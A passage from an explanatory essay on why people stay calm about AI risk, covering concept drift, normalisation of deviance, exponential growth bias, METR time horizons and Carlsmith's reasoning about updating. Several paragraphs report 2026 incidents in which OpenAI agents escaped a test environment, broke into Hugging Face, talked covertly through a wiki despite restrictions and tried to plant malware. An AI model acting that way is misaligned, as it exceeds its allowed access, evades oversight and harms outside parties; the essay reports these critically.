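Santoro and Monin also tested whether news of AI changes people's idea of what makes them human. They asked 200 people how far humans and AI possessed each of 20 traits. People saw a small gap between humans and AI on ten traits, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and a large gap on the other ten, which included humour, morality, love and holding beliefs. About 800 others then read an article about either advances in AI or trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Compared with those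 who read about trees, those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack. In another experiment, a brief mention of progress in AI produced the same result.

Santoro and Monin named this result the AI effect, but it differs from the older idea. The researchers had expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential to being human. Instead, those people rated the traits machines lacked as more essential and did not lower their ratings of logic or language. The questions were about being human and did not mention intelligence or danger, so the study is only indirect evidence that redefinition keeps people calm. If anything, people who feel a need to defend what is special about humans may be reacting to AI as a threat.

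Standards can also move in the other direction. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people attribute a humanlike mind to a machine with social and emotional skills, they come to see actual people as less human and may treat them worse. Santoro and Monin note in a summary of their own research that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar. They wonder whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI and stop adjusting their idea of humanity.

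People tend to broaden a category as examples of it become rarer, which may contribute to the AI effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the researchers cut the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50 to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about the change, and when they told them to be consistent and offered a $10 bonus to the five who managed it best. Further experiments produced the same pattern with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

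Impressive feats by AI have become more common, so the closest parallel is a version of the experiment in which the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent. The students then narrowed their idea of blue and rejected borderline dots that they had previously accepted. People who see a remarkable AI result every week might likewise start to call only ever greater results remarkable. But this version had only 22 participants and used only dots, so it is weak evidence of how people judge technology.

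Levari and colleagues distinguish concepts that should change with circumstances from those that should not. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas should accept a speckled one as ripe, but a radiologist who sees few tumours should not start finding them in healthy tissue. The standard for calling an AI system "impressive" can drift with little harm, but the standard for "too dangerous to release" is more like the radiologist's and should stay fixed. If dangerous systems became common, people who judged each one against the rest would start to let borderline cases through.

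### Wonders that become routine

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known description of this process in AI, and he welcomes it. *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, argues that the world has already entered the transition to superintelligence and that it feels less strange than one would expect. (The *singularity* is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass people and technological change becomes extremely fast.) He writes that people went quickly from amazement that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it would write a beautiful novel, and from being impressed by a small computer program to wondering when AI would create a whole company. He concludes, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum that people expect.

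Altman's examples describe rising expectations, which is normalisation, and he may well be right about them. He also says that after some initial shock most people are "pretty used to it", which could mean that their standards have shifted, that their feelings have faded, or neither. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, supports the last reading by arguing that people are used to AI only in that they have found ways to mostly ignore it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses and don't notice how much more the systems can do. If they have never looked closely at what AI can do, they have not adjusted their standards to it.

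The essay itself might also encourage normalisation. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter commentary, argues that the phrase about wonders makes radical change "feel digestible". It suggests that Altman may have seen a Pew survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans took a positive view of AI, against 56 per cent of experts, and wanted to calm people down. Altman does have a commercial interest in a calm public, but he also writes in the essay that safety problems remain unsolved and that whole classes of jobs will disappear, which suggests he was not trying to hide the scale of the change.

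In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In Altman's version, the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so it may be hard to recognise, and there is no point at which anyone should become alarmed.

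Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not show that the singularity had arrived. The agents had escaped from their test environment, but they were still pursuing a task that people had set them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The distinction is sensible, because a system that chooses its own goals and can keep itself running would be more dangerous than one that cheats on a test. Still, a critic might say that Jackson was changing the standard, since an escape would once have seemed alarming enough. The distinction would become suspect if the next incident involved a system with its own goals and people then found another reason to discount it.

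### Normalisation of deviance

Engineers and managers can normalise warning signs too. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she called what had gone wrong the *normalisation of deviance*. People in an organisation repeatedly accept departures from their own standards because nothing terrible has followed, until they see those departures as normal.

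The joint's design allowed for no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and kept flying. When later flights came back with more erosion, they compared it with what they had already accepted. After one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, objected that a bridge has no safety factor if its beams were never supposed to crack and one has cracked a third of the way through.

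Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Before each flight, staff formally reviewed the damage and recorded it as an acceptable risk. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but their own paperwork had accepted the damage for years. Vaughan also described how information became weaker as it passed up the organisation, so that senior people never saw the whole pattern.

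AI companies had several warning signs in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan note that after the attack on Hugging Face in July, other cases came to light in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and tried to upload malicious software to a repository that programmers rely on. MacDonald (2026) writes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki forum before Reuters reported it in early September.

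On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Ten days later Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four more detailed disclosures in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

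The table compares what Vaughan found at NASA with what had become public about the AI companies by mid-October.

| NASA before *Challenger* | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Damage to the rings recurred over several years | Agents repeatedly broke out of the limits set for them |
| Every flight returned safely | Most episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies |
| Reviews reclassified the damage as acceptable | OpenAI rated two incidents critical |
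| Flights continued | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice |

The upper half of the table fits Vaughan's account well, because repeated trouble without serious harm leads people to relax their standards. The lower half does not fit, because a company that has normalised an incident doesn't call it critical or stop work over it. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, dates the second pause to late September, so at least whoever ordered it did not yet see the incidents as routine after more than two months of them.

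It is less clear what the engineers thought before July. OpenAI may have kept quiet about the wiki because it feared bad publicity, because nobody senior knew, or because the people who did know thought it too ordinary to mention. Only the last would be normalisation of deviance. OpenAI took months to find some incidents, which fits Vaughan's point about information getting lost better than it fits normalisation, since people can't get used to something they haven't noticed. To find out, investigators would need the companies' internal records, so that they could check whether staff rated similar incidents as less serious as the year went on, and whether anybody rewrote a rule after an agent had broken it.

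So far, the public's response looks even less like normalisation. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in mid-September that the incidents had intensified concern and brought calls to slow development. The reporting might still change what people regard as normal. A single break-in was a sensation in July, and by the end of September Parekh was writing of a flood. Among tens of thousands of episodes, an agent that gets round one restriction to finish a task may no longer seem newsworthy, much as the students stopped calling borderline dots blue when blue dots became common.

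Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, complained that the American government had not opened an investigation or even made a statement. He asked readers to imagine the reaction if Chinese AI had done the same things. This comparison tests for favouritism, because it changes only who is responsible. If Americans would be outraged at a Chinese company but are calm about OpenAI, they are applying different standards to the two, and they could have done so from the first incident. Normalisation would mean that the government would have acted on the same conduct in July but would no longer do so in December.

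OpenAI's pauses do not prove that it will keep its standards. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after *Challenger* and redesigned the joint. During later launches, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, which the design did not allow either. The shuttles returned safely, and managers gradually began to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, and seven more people died.

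## Recognising a trend without reacting to it

A person may stay calm about a growing danger because she doesn't realise how fast it is growing, or she may know exactly how fast and still feel nothing. Showing her the arithmetic might help in the first case, but in the second she has already done it. Psychologists have studied the failure to foresee growth since the 1970s, using number puzzles, loans and epidemics. The best account of recognising growth and remaining unmoved is a 2023 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used himself as the main example.

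### Why people underestimate growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. A £1,000 debt left unpaid for 30 years at 10 per cent annual interest grows to about £17,400, but the borrower might expect to owe only £4,000 because she counts £100 of interest for each year.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the bias in 1975 by asking people to continue a rising series by intuition. In one experiment 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Their errors followed a simple pattern. They seemed to multiply by the same factor at every step, which is the right method, but the factor was much too small. If the true factor was e^*b* (where e ≈ 2.72), people behaved as though it was

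perceived factor = α × e^(β*b*)

with α about 1 and β usually below 0.2. Take the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last, so that *b* = 1. Five steps later it reaches about 22,000. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by only 1.22 each time and arrives at about 400, which the series reaches in a single step.

Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that showing people more of an exponential series doesn't help them extend it. They had more success when they inverted the numbers, for instance by describing crowding as land per person instead of people per square kilometre. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with falling series, although only about a quarter got the numerical ones right. In *Analyzing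 the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that the 521 people they tested on graphs extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were scattered.

The bias can cost people money. Suppose a woman buys $1,000 of furniture and pays in 12 monthly instalments of $100. She may think the interest rate is 20 per cent, because she pays $200 on top of the $1,000 price. But she repays part of the loan every month, so on average she owes only about half of it, and the true rate is about 35 per cent a year. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used a similar question from an American survey to measure the bias. They found that households that underestimated interest rates by more tended to borrow more and save less.

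The Covid pandemic let researchers study the bias in a real emergency. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in March 2020, when cases in the United States were doubling every three days. In one, people guessed how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. They thought the epidemic was growing by a similar number of cases each day, though they did not think it was small.

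In another experiment, participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Some first estimated the number for four dates in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the others', and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. The evidence for the change in support was weaker than for the change in estimates, as a difference in support this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time if the extra steps had no effect. But the experiment suggests that correcting people's arithmetic can change what they want done, at least about a threat that already dominates the news.

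The way growth is described also affects people's forecasts. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read that cases were rising by 26 per cent a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. At that rate, just under 1,000 cases would become about a million in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000 in the group that read the percentage and 256,000 in the group that read the doubling time. Participants also estimated how many cases would be avoided by lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight. The median guess was 82,000, but the right answer was about 984,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that most people's estimates of this benefit were smaller even than the difference between their own forecasts for the faster and slower growth. People who underestimate growth may therefore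 also see little point in slowing it.

### Extending METR's trend by a year

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model works.

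In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate continues for another year, the horizon will be

27 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 27 × 10.1 ≈ 270 hours

Someone who thinks in straight lines would reason that the horizon grew by 26 hours in 20 months, or 1.3 hours a month, and expect

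27 + 12 × 1.3 ≈ 43 hours

The linear forecast is a task of about one working week, and the exponential forecast is a task of nearly seven. After two years, the linear forecast would be 58 hours and the exponential one roughly 2,700. The table shows that the exponential forecast depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Straight line since March 2025 | 43 hours |
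| Doubling every 7 months, the average for 2019–2025 | 89 hours |
| Doubling every 4.2 months, as the growth from 1 to 27 hours implies | 195 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours |

Even the slowest exponential gives about twice as many hours as the straight line. But the two starting figures come from different tests, so any line or curve that joins them is rough. METR had warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for such uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

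Trends can also slow. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a single training run would have cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, and no company spent close to that. METR sees no sign yet that the growth in time horizons is slowing, but it notes that a curve that later flattens looks exponential at the start.

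A horizon of 270 hours would not mean that AI could do seven weeks of any job, because most of the tasks concern software and a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. A horizon ten times as long would also not mean ten times the danger, since the harm a system could do depends on which tasks it can complete and who controls it.

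Specialists who know about exponential growth still find the trend hard to forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best measured horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR measured a new model at roughly 12 hours. In March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November measurement was 27 hours, which made her original forecast nearly right, although the newer tasks are harder, so the comparison is loose.

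Other specialists have expected too much progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress turned out to be faster than the historical average, but not that fast. Both forecasters knew that progress followed a curve rather than a straight line, but they were unsure how steep it was.

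Most people have never seen METR's chart, and nobody seems to have tested how they would extend it. The public expects AI to master day-long software tasks years later than experts expect. Exponential growth bias could explain this gap, but so could not knowing what the best models can already do. An experiment like Lammers's, in which half the participants work out the time horizon one doubling at a time, could distinguish between these explanations and show whether the exercise changes views on regulation.

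Showing the office worker a steeper curve would probably have little effect, because she already believes that AI could be catastrophic within ten years.

### Head and gut

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith observes that many people who try a newly released model become much more worried about AI, even though they could have predicted that a better model was coming. He explains this by distinguishing the *head*, a person's considered beliefs, from the *gut*, what feels real to that person.

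He laughed when he first heard about the danger from AI, at a picnic in 2013. A few years later he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took the argument seriously, but the danger still felt abstract. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured burnt cities, but he had no such image for AI. He asked someone in the institute's kitchen how to imagine AI killing people, and they answered "whirling knives".

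At the time, Carlsmith took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. A gut feeling can reflect things that a person has noticed but can't put into words, and he still thinks that people who don't feel what they believe should ask why. But he now gives the feeling less weight, because people often feel nothing about future events that nobody disputes. A young man who enlists may know that some of his friends will die, and still not grasp what that means until he is in a trench. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a bad scan can change how a person lives. Carlsmith's friend Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, compares calling the danger abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

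Carlsmith also noticed himself having a gut reaction to news he had expected. In April 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where they made friends and arranged a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it, he felt more inclined to believe that he might be living in a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed, but his gut feeling had not changed then.

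Like the younger Carlsmith, the office worker accepts Hubinger's warning intellectually but instinctively expects next year to be much like this one. If Carlsmith is right, her calm is weak evidence that the warning is false. It isn't evidence that the warning is true either, since people are also calm about dangers that don't exist.

### Imagining GPT-6 from a distance

Carlsmith shows how the gut can distort a probability with an example about GPT-6, which was a hypothetical model when he wrote. Suppose a woman in 2023 is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. Faced with such a model, she would put the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent. If GPT-6 turned out to be disappointing, she would put it at 10 per cent. Her estimate in 2023 should therefore be

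0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is years away, and she can't feel how frightening it would be. She guesses that meeting it would take her only to 20 per cent, which gives

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

She has misjudged her own future opinion, not the technology, because she expects a frightening model with the same 80 per cent confidence in both calculations. When the model arrives, she will jump to 50 per cent, even though it is just what she predicted.

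A bet makes the inconsistency visible. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. She agrees in 2023 to sell one for $30, on condition that the sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her at that point, so she looks forward to a $10 profit. When the time comes she values it at $50 and must part with it for $30. (Carlsmith admits that collecting the winnings would be a problem.)

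He had made a similar mistake himself. In a report published in 2021 he gave a 5 per cent probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He also gave a 65 per cent probability that people would build the advanced systems such a catastrophe would require. Together the two figures meant that, if the systems did get built, the chance of catastrophe was

5% ÷ 65% = 7.7%

So he was predicting that, faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 per cent confident that things would go well. When he thought about it, he expected to be far more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He accepts that new evidence may have justified the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong the first time.

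### A limit on how much more worried one can expect to become

The example relies on a general rule that if a person's beliefs are consistent, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she would already know of a correction she hasn't made.

This sets a limit on how much alarm she can expect in future. Suppose her probability of catastrophe is now *p*, and she thinks there is a chance *q* that it will later be at least *x* times as high. In all other cases it will be at least zero, because no probability can be negative. The average must therefore satisfy

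*p* ≥ *q* × (*x* × *p*) + (1 − *q*) × 0

and dividing both sides by *x* × *p* gives

*q* ≤ 1 ÷ *x*

She should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that her probability will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold. She reaches these limits only if every other outcome would reduce her estimate to zero. The rule covers a rise at any point in the future, since she can apply it to the moment when her estimate first gets that high.

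If the office worker puts the danger at 2 per cent, for example, she can give herself at most a one in five chance of ever reaching Hubinger's 10 per cent. If she thinks that another frightening incident or two would probably raise her estimate that far, and that such incidents are likely, 2 per cent is already too low.

The rule constrains people with extreme opinions the most. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Anyone who accepts that figure must be at least 99.99 per cent sure that no evidence will ever raise their estimate to 0.2 per cent. If they also think that the next impressive model is more likely than not to appear, its appearance can at most double their estimate to one in 2.5 million, which is still too low to cause alarm. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 per cent certain that AI will kill everyone must think there is at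 most a 1 per cent chance that their certainty will ever drop to 99 per cent.

### When a predictable change is rational

People sometimes take the rule to mean that a rational person can never predict in which direction her opinion will move, but Carlsmith shows that she often can. Suppose a voter is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She is also 99 per cent sure that she will soon be more confident. She shouldn't become certain in advance, because the likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall:

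0.99 × (+1 point) + 0.01 × (−99 points) = 0

It can even be rational to expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith takes from Grace, a woman is in a boat on a river and is 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is now 0.8 × 10 per cent, or 8 per cent. If she passes the first mile without seeing a sign, it rises to 10 per cent. She is therefore 80 per cent confident that she will be more frightened in a mile's time, although she expects to survive.

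Some sceptics about AI are in this position. They think that people will probably build very advanced systems and that these will probably be safe. Each year in which progress doesn't stall makes such systems more likely, so these sceptics should become slightly more worried until they learn how dangerous the systems are. A steady rise in someone's concern is therefore poor evidence that she was irrational before, though the size of the rise is better evidence. In the boat, the missing sign justifies an increase of two percentage points. If the woman raises her estimate to 50 per cent instead, either she has noticed something unexpected about the river or she never believed her original figures.

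### Whether to trust the gut later

The GPT-6 example assumes that the woman's reaction up close, 50 per cent, is the one to trust. Feelings at close range can also mislead. A man who is afraid of flying knows that once he is in his seat he will think a crash quite likely. He should not raise his estimate before he leaves home, because his fear contains no information about the aircraft. Carlsmith accepts this, but says he tends to trust his future self's view of AI because his future self will have seen much more.

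This defence is only partly convincing, because the future self will know more but will also be standing in front of the machine. His new knowledge is a reason to defer to him, but being closer to the machine might simply make him panic. The arithmetic can't settle this, since the woman could make her beliefs consistent either by worrying more now or by deciding now to discount her later fright. One way to choose is to ask what a well-informed person would think after reading every test result for the model without ever talking to it. If that person would also say 50 per cent, the woman's later alarm probably isn't just panic.

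People may also feel less fear when the event arrives. Carlsmith suspects that someone who has long dreaded an AI that can plan or write software will meet it amid the ordinary details of her life and conclude that it can't be the frightening thing she imagined. He thinks people should take this calm seriously too, because anyone who counts only frightening experiences as evidence will end up frightened whatever happens. But a person can also become calm through repetition, without learning anything, and that calm deserves no more trust than the passenger's fear. Whether her fear has grown or faded, it helps to ask what she has learned in the meantime.

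People may also not have stable probabilities at all. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a large change, but she only replaced one made-up number with another. Many people's estimates of the risk from AI may be similarly made up. Carlsmith's own worry also goes up and down. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom strikes him as oddly specific.

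A reader of the essay worked out how much of this a consistent person could expect. Going from 20 to 30 per cent has a probability of at most 20 ÷ 30, or 2/3. Going back to 20 per cent means that the chance of *no* catastrophe rises from 70 to 80 per cent, which has a probability of at most 70 ÷ 80, or 7/8. The chance of ten such swings in a row is therefore at most

(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Someone who expects to swing like this every month is not reasoning consistently. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so a different part influences them each day. If so, the average of a person's answers over many days would be a better guide to what they believe than their answer the morning after a frightening headline.

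Another objection comes from economics. For years, forecasters and financial markets expected American interest rates to recover, but rates kept falling, so the forecasts came down repeatedly. Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed that rational people could make a long run of errors like this while learning how a changing process works, because they can't tell at first whether a change is temporary. The errors look predictable only in hindsight.

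Forecasts of AI progress could go wrong in the same way. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A forecaster who trusted the long-run average would have expected too little progress each year. This was defensible in 2024, when one fast year might have been luck, but harder to defend after two more. Someone who has had to revise her forecast upwards three times in a row should suspect her method, even if each revision seemed reasonable at the time.

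Carlsmith doesn't want the rule to stop anyone from changing their mind. Someone who said 0.1 per cent last year and now believes 10 per cent should say "oops" and try to be right from now on, rather than lower her estimate to look consistent. He also distinguishes getting the probability right from feeling frightened, and warns that making the danger more vivid can harm some people.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

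On 13 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, announced a large change in his AI forecast, which he says happened over about three months. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. In July 2025 he had given a 60 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast.

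Patel argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and that AI research is similar in the ways that matter. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need either, because they want a method that trains a better model and can test a method by trying it. He adds that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, about two years earlier, because the main ideas already existed and somebody only had to combine them. Persistent machines with wide knowledge should be good at combining existing ideas.

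Much of this was available before the summer. In June, the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026) stated that mathematics was already showing "very concretely" what AI progress in other fields would look like. By then, the research group Epoch AI had found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, and had pointed out that work in these areas is easy to check. The transformer dates from 2017, so its history was also available. The table separates what Patel could have used in June from what he could not.

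| What Patel relies on | Available in June 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answers | Yes |
| Much of AI research consists of trying methods and measuring the result | Yes |
| AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours | No, though the trend pointed that way |
| At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of coding agents a day | No |
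| AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August | No |
| Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of AI | No |

The figures from inside the companies are the best candidates for new evidence, because an outsider could not have worked them out from published trends. OpenAI's spending shows how heavily its researchers use AI, but not how much they gain from it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is more direct, and METR staff had spent three months inside the company. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

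Whether this evidence justifies so large a change depends on what Patel believed before, which he did not express as a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave superintelligence by 2030 a 15 per cent chance in June and a 60 per cent chance in November. Because the estimate rose fourfold, he should have given such a rise at most a 25 per cent chance in June, which makes it unusual but not absurd. His odds rose from 15:85 to 60:40, an increase of about 8.5 times. To justify that increase, the events of the summer and autumn would have to be about 8.5 times as likely in a world where superintelligence arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't.

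The mathematics alone seems to be weak support for that, because AI could keep solving well-defined problems in either world. METR's findings make it more plausible. Patel therefore seems to have changed his mind for two reasons. He learned something important about how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies, and he also seems to have started taking seriously an inference whose main premises he already accepted. His essay dwells on how "crazy" the pace in mathematics has been, which fits Carlsmith's description of gut feeling catching up with what a person already believes, but someone responding to evidence could write that way too.

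Patel was also giving up a view he had defended. When a reader who uses AI at work every day told him that it was not nearly as capable as he claimed, Patel answered that he had himself argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less useful (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Someone with a good reason for scepticism can rationally hold out until the evidence is strong, and then appear to change their mind suddenly.

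Other well-informed people have not moved as far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that even a 20 per cent chance called for serious planning. A week earlier, METR had found that its staff could not use any of the tests that models had designed. This also counts against Patel's view, because designing good tests is part of AI research and is hard to check automatically.

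Patel changed his estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. This doesn't mean he thinks it is more dangerous, though a shorter wait leaves less time to make it safe. His case would be easier to judge if he had written down in June what he would conclude from AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the autumn. Readers could then compare that prediction with what he concluded in November. A match would show that the evidence moved him as he had expected. A prediction that he would still expect to wait most of a decade would show that he had failed to imagine how the news would affect him.

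## How other people's calm keeps people calm

Most of the explanations so far concern what happens in one person's mind. But suppose the office worker read about Hubinger's estimate in a canteen full of colleagues. Some of them had probably seen the same headline, and none looked alarmed. Each person's calm, including hers, may be one reason the others stayed calm.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and others sat in groups of three with no actors. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on this research, gives the results.

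| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |
| Three students | 38% (three of eight groups) |

The last figure is lower than it looks, because a group of three had three chances to produce a report. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as people were alone, the share of groups with at least one report would have been about

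1 − 0.25³ = 98 per cent

Eight groups is a small sample, but at that rate five or more would stay silent by chance only about once in 20 million repeats of the experiment. Some students stayed seated even when the smoke made them cough.

Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) quotes the researchers' account of their interviews with the students who stayed in the room. The students had decided that the smoke was steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. They did not say they had been afraid of looking silly, and almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

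### Three reasons to stay seated

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three things that stop witnesses from acting, which are social influence, audience inhibition and diffusion of responsibility.

*Social influence* here means taking other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. This can be sensible, since three people who doubt that smoke is dangerous may know more than one. But it can also lead people to count the same evidence several times. Suppose the office worker puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent, and thinks a colleague would look calm 95 per cent of the time if AI were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. One calm colleague should then lower her estimate to 8.6 per cent. Ten should lower it to 2 per cent if each had judged the matter independently. But if nine of them are calm only because the tenth is, her estimate should fall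 only to 8.6 per cent, because the ten provide no more evidence than one.

*Audience inhibition* is the fear of embarrassment. A student who runs from a room because they mistook steam for smoke looks foolish, and someone who brings up human extinction from AI over lunch may look like a crank.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each witness feels less obliged to act when others could. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied it separately by having people overhear what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Participants believed that either nobody else, one other person or four others could hear it. They could not see one another, so they could not take comfort from a calm face and had little reason to worry about looking foolish. People who thought they were the only witness still responded much faster, on average in less than a third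 of the time taken by those who thought four others could hear.

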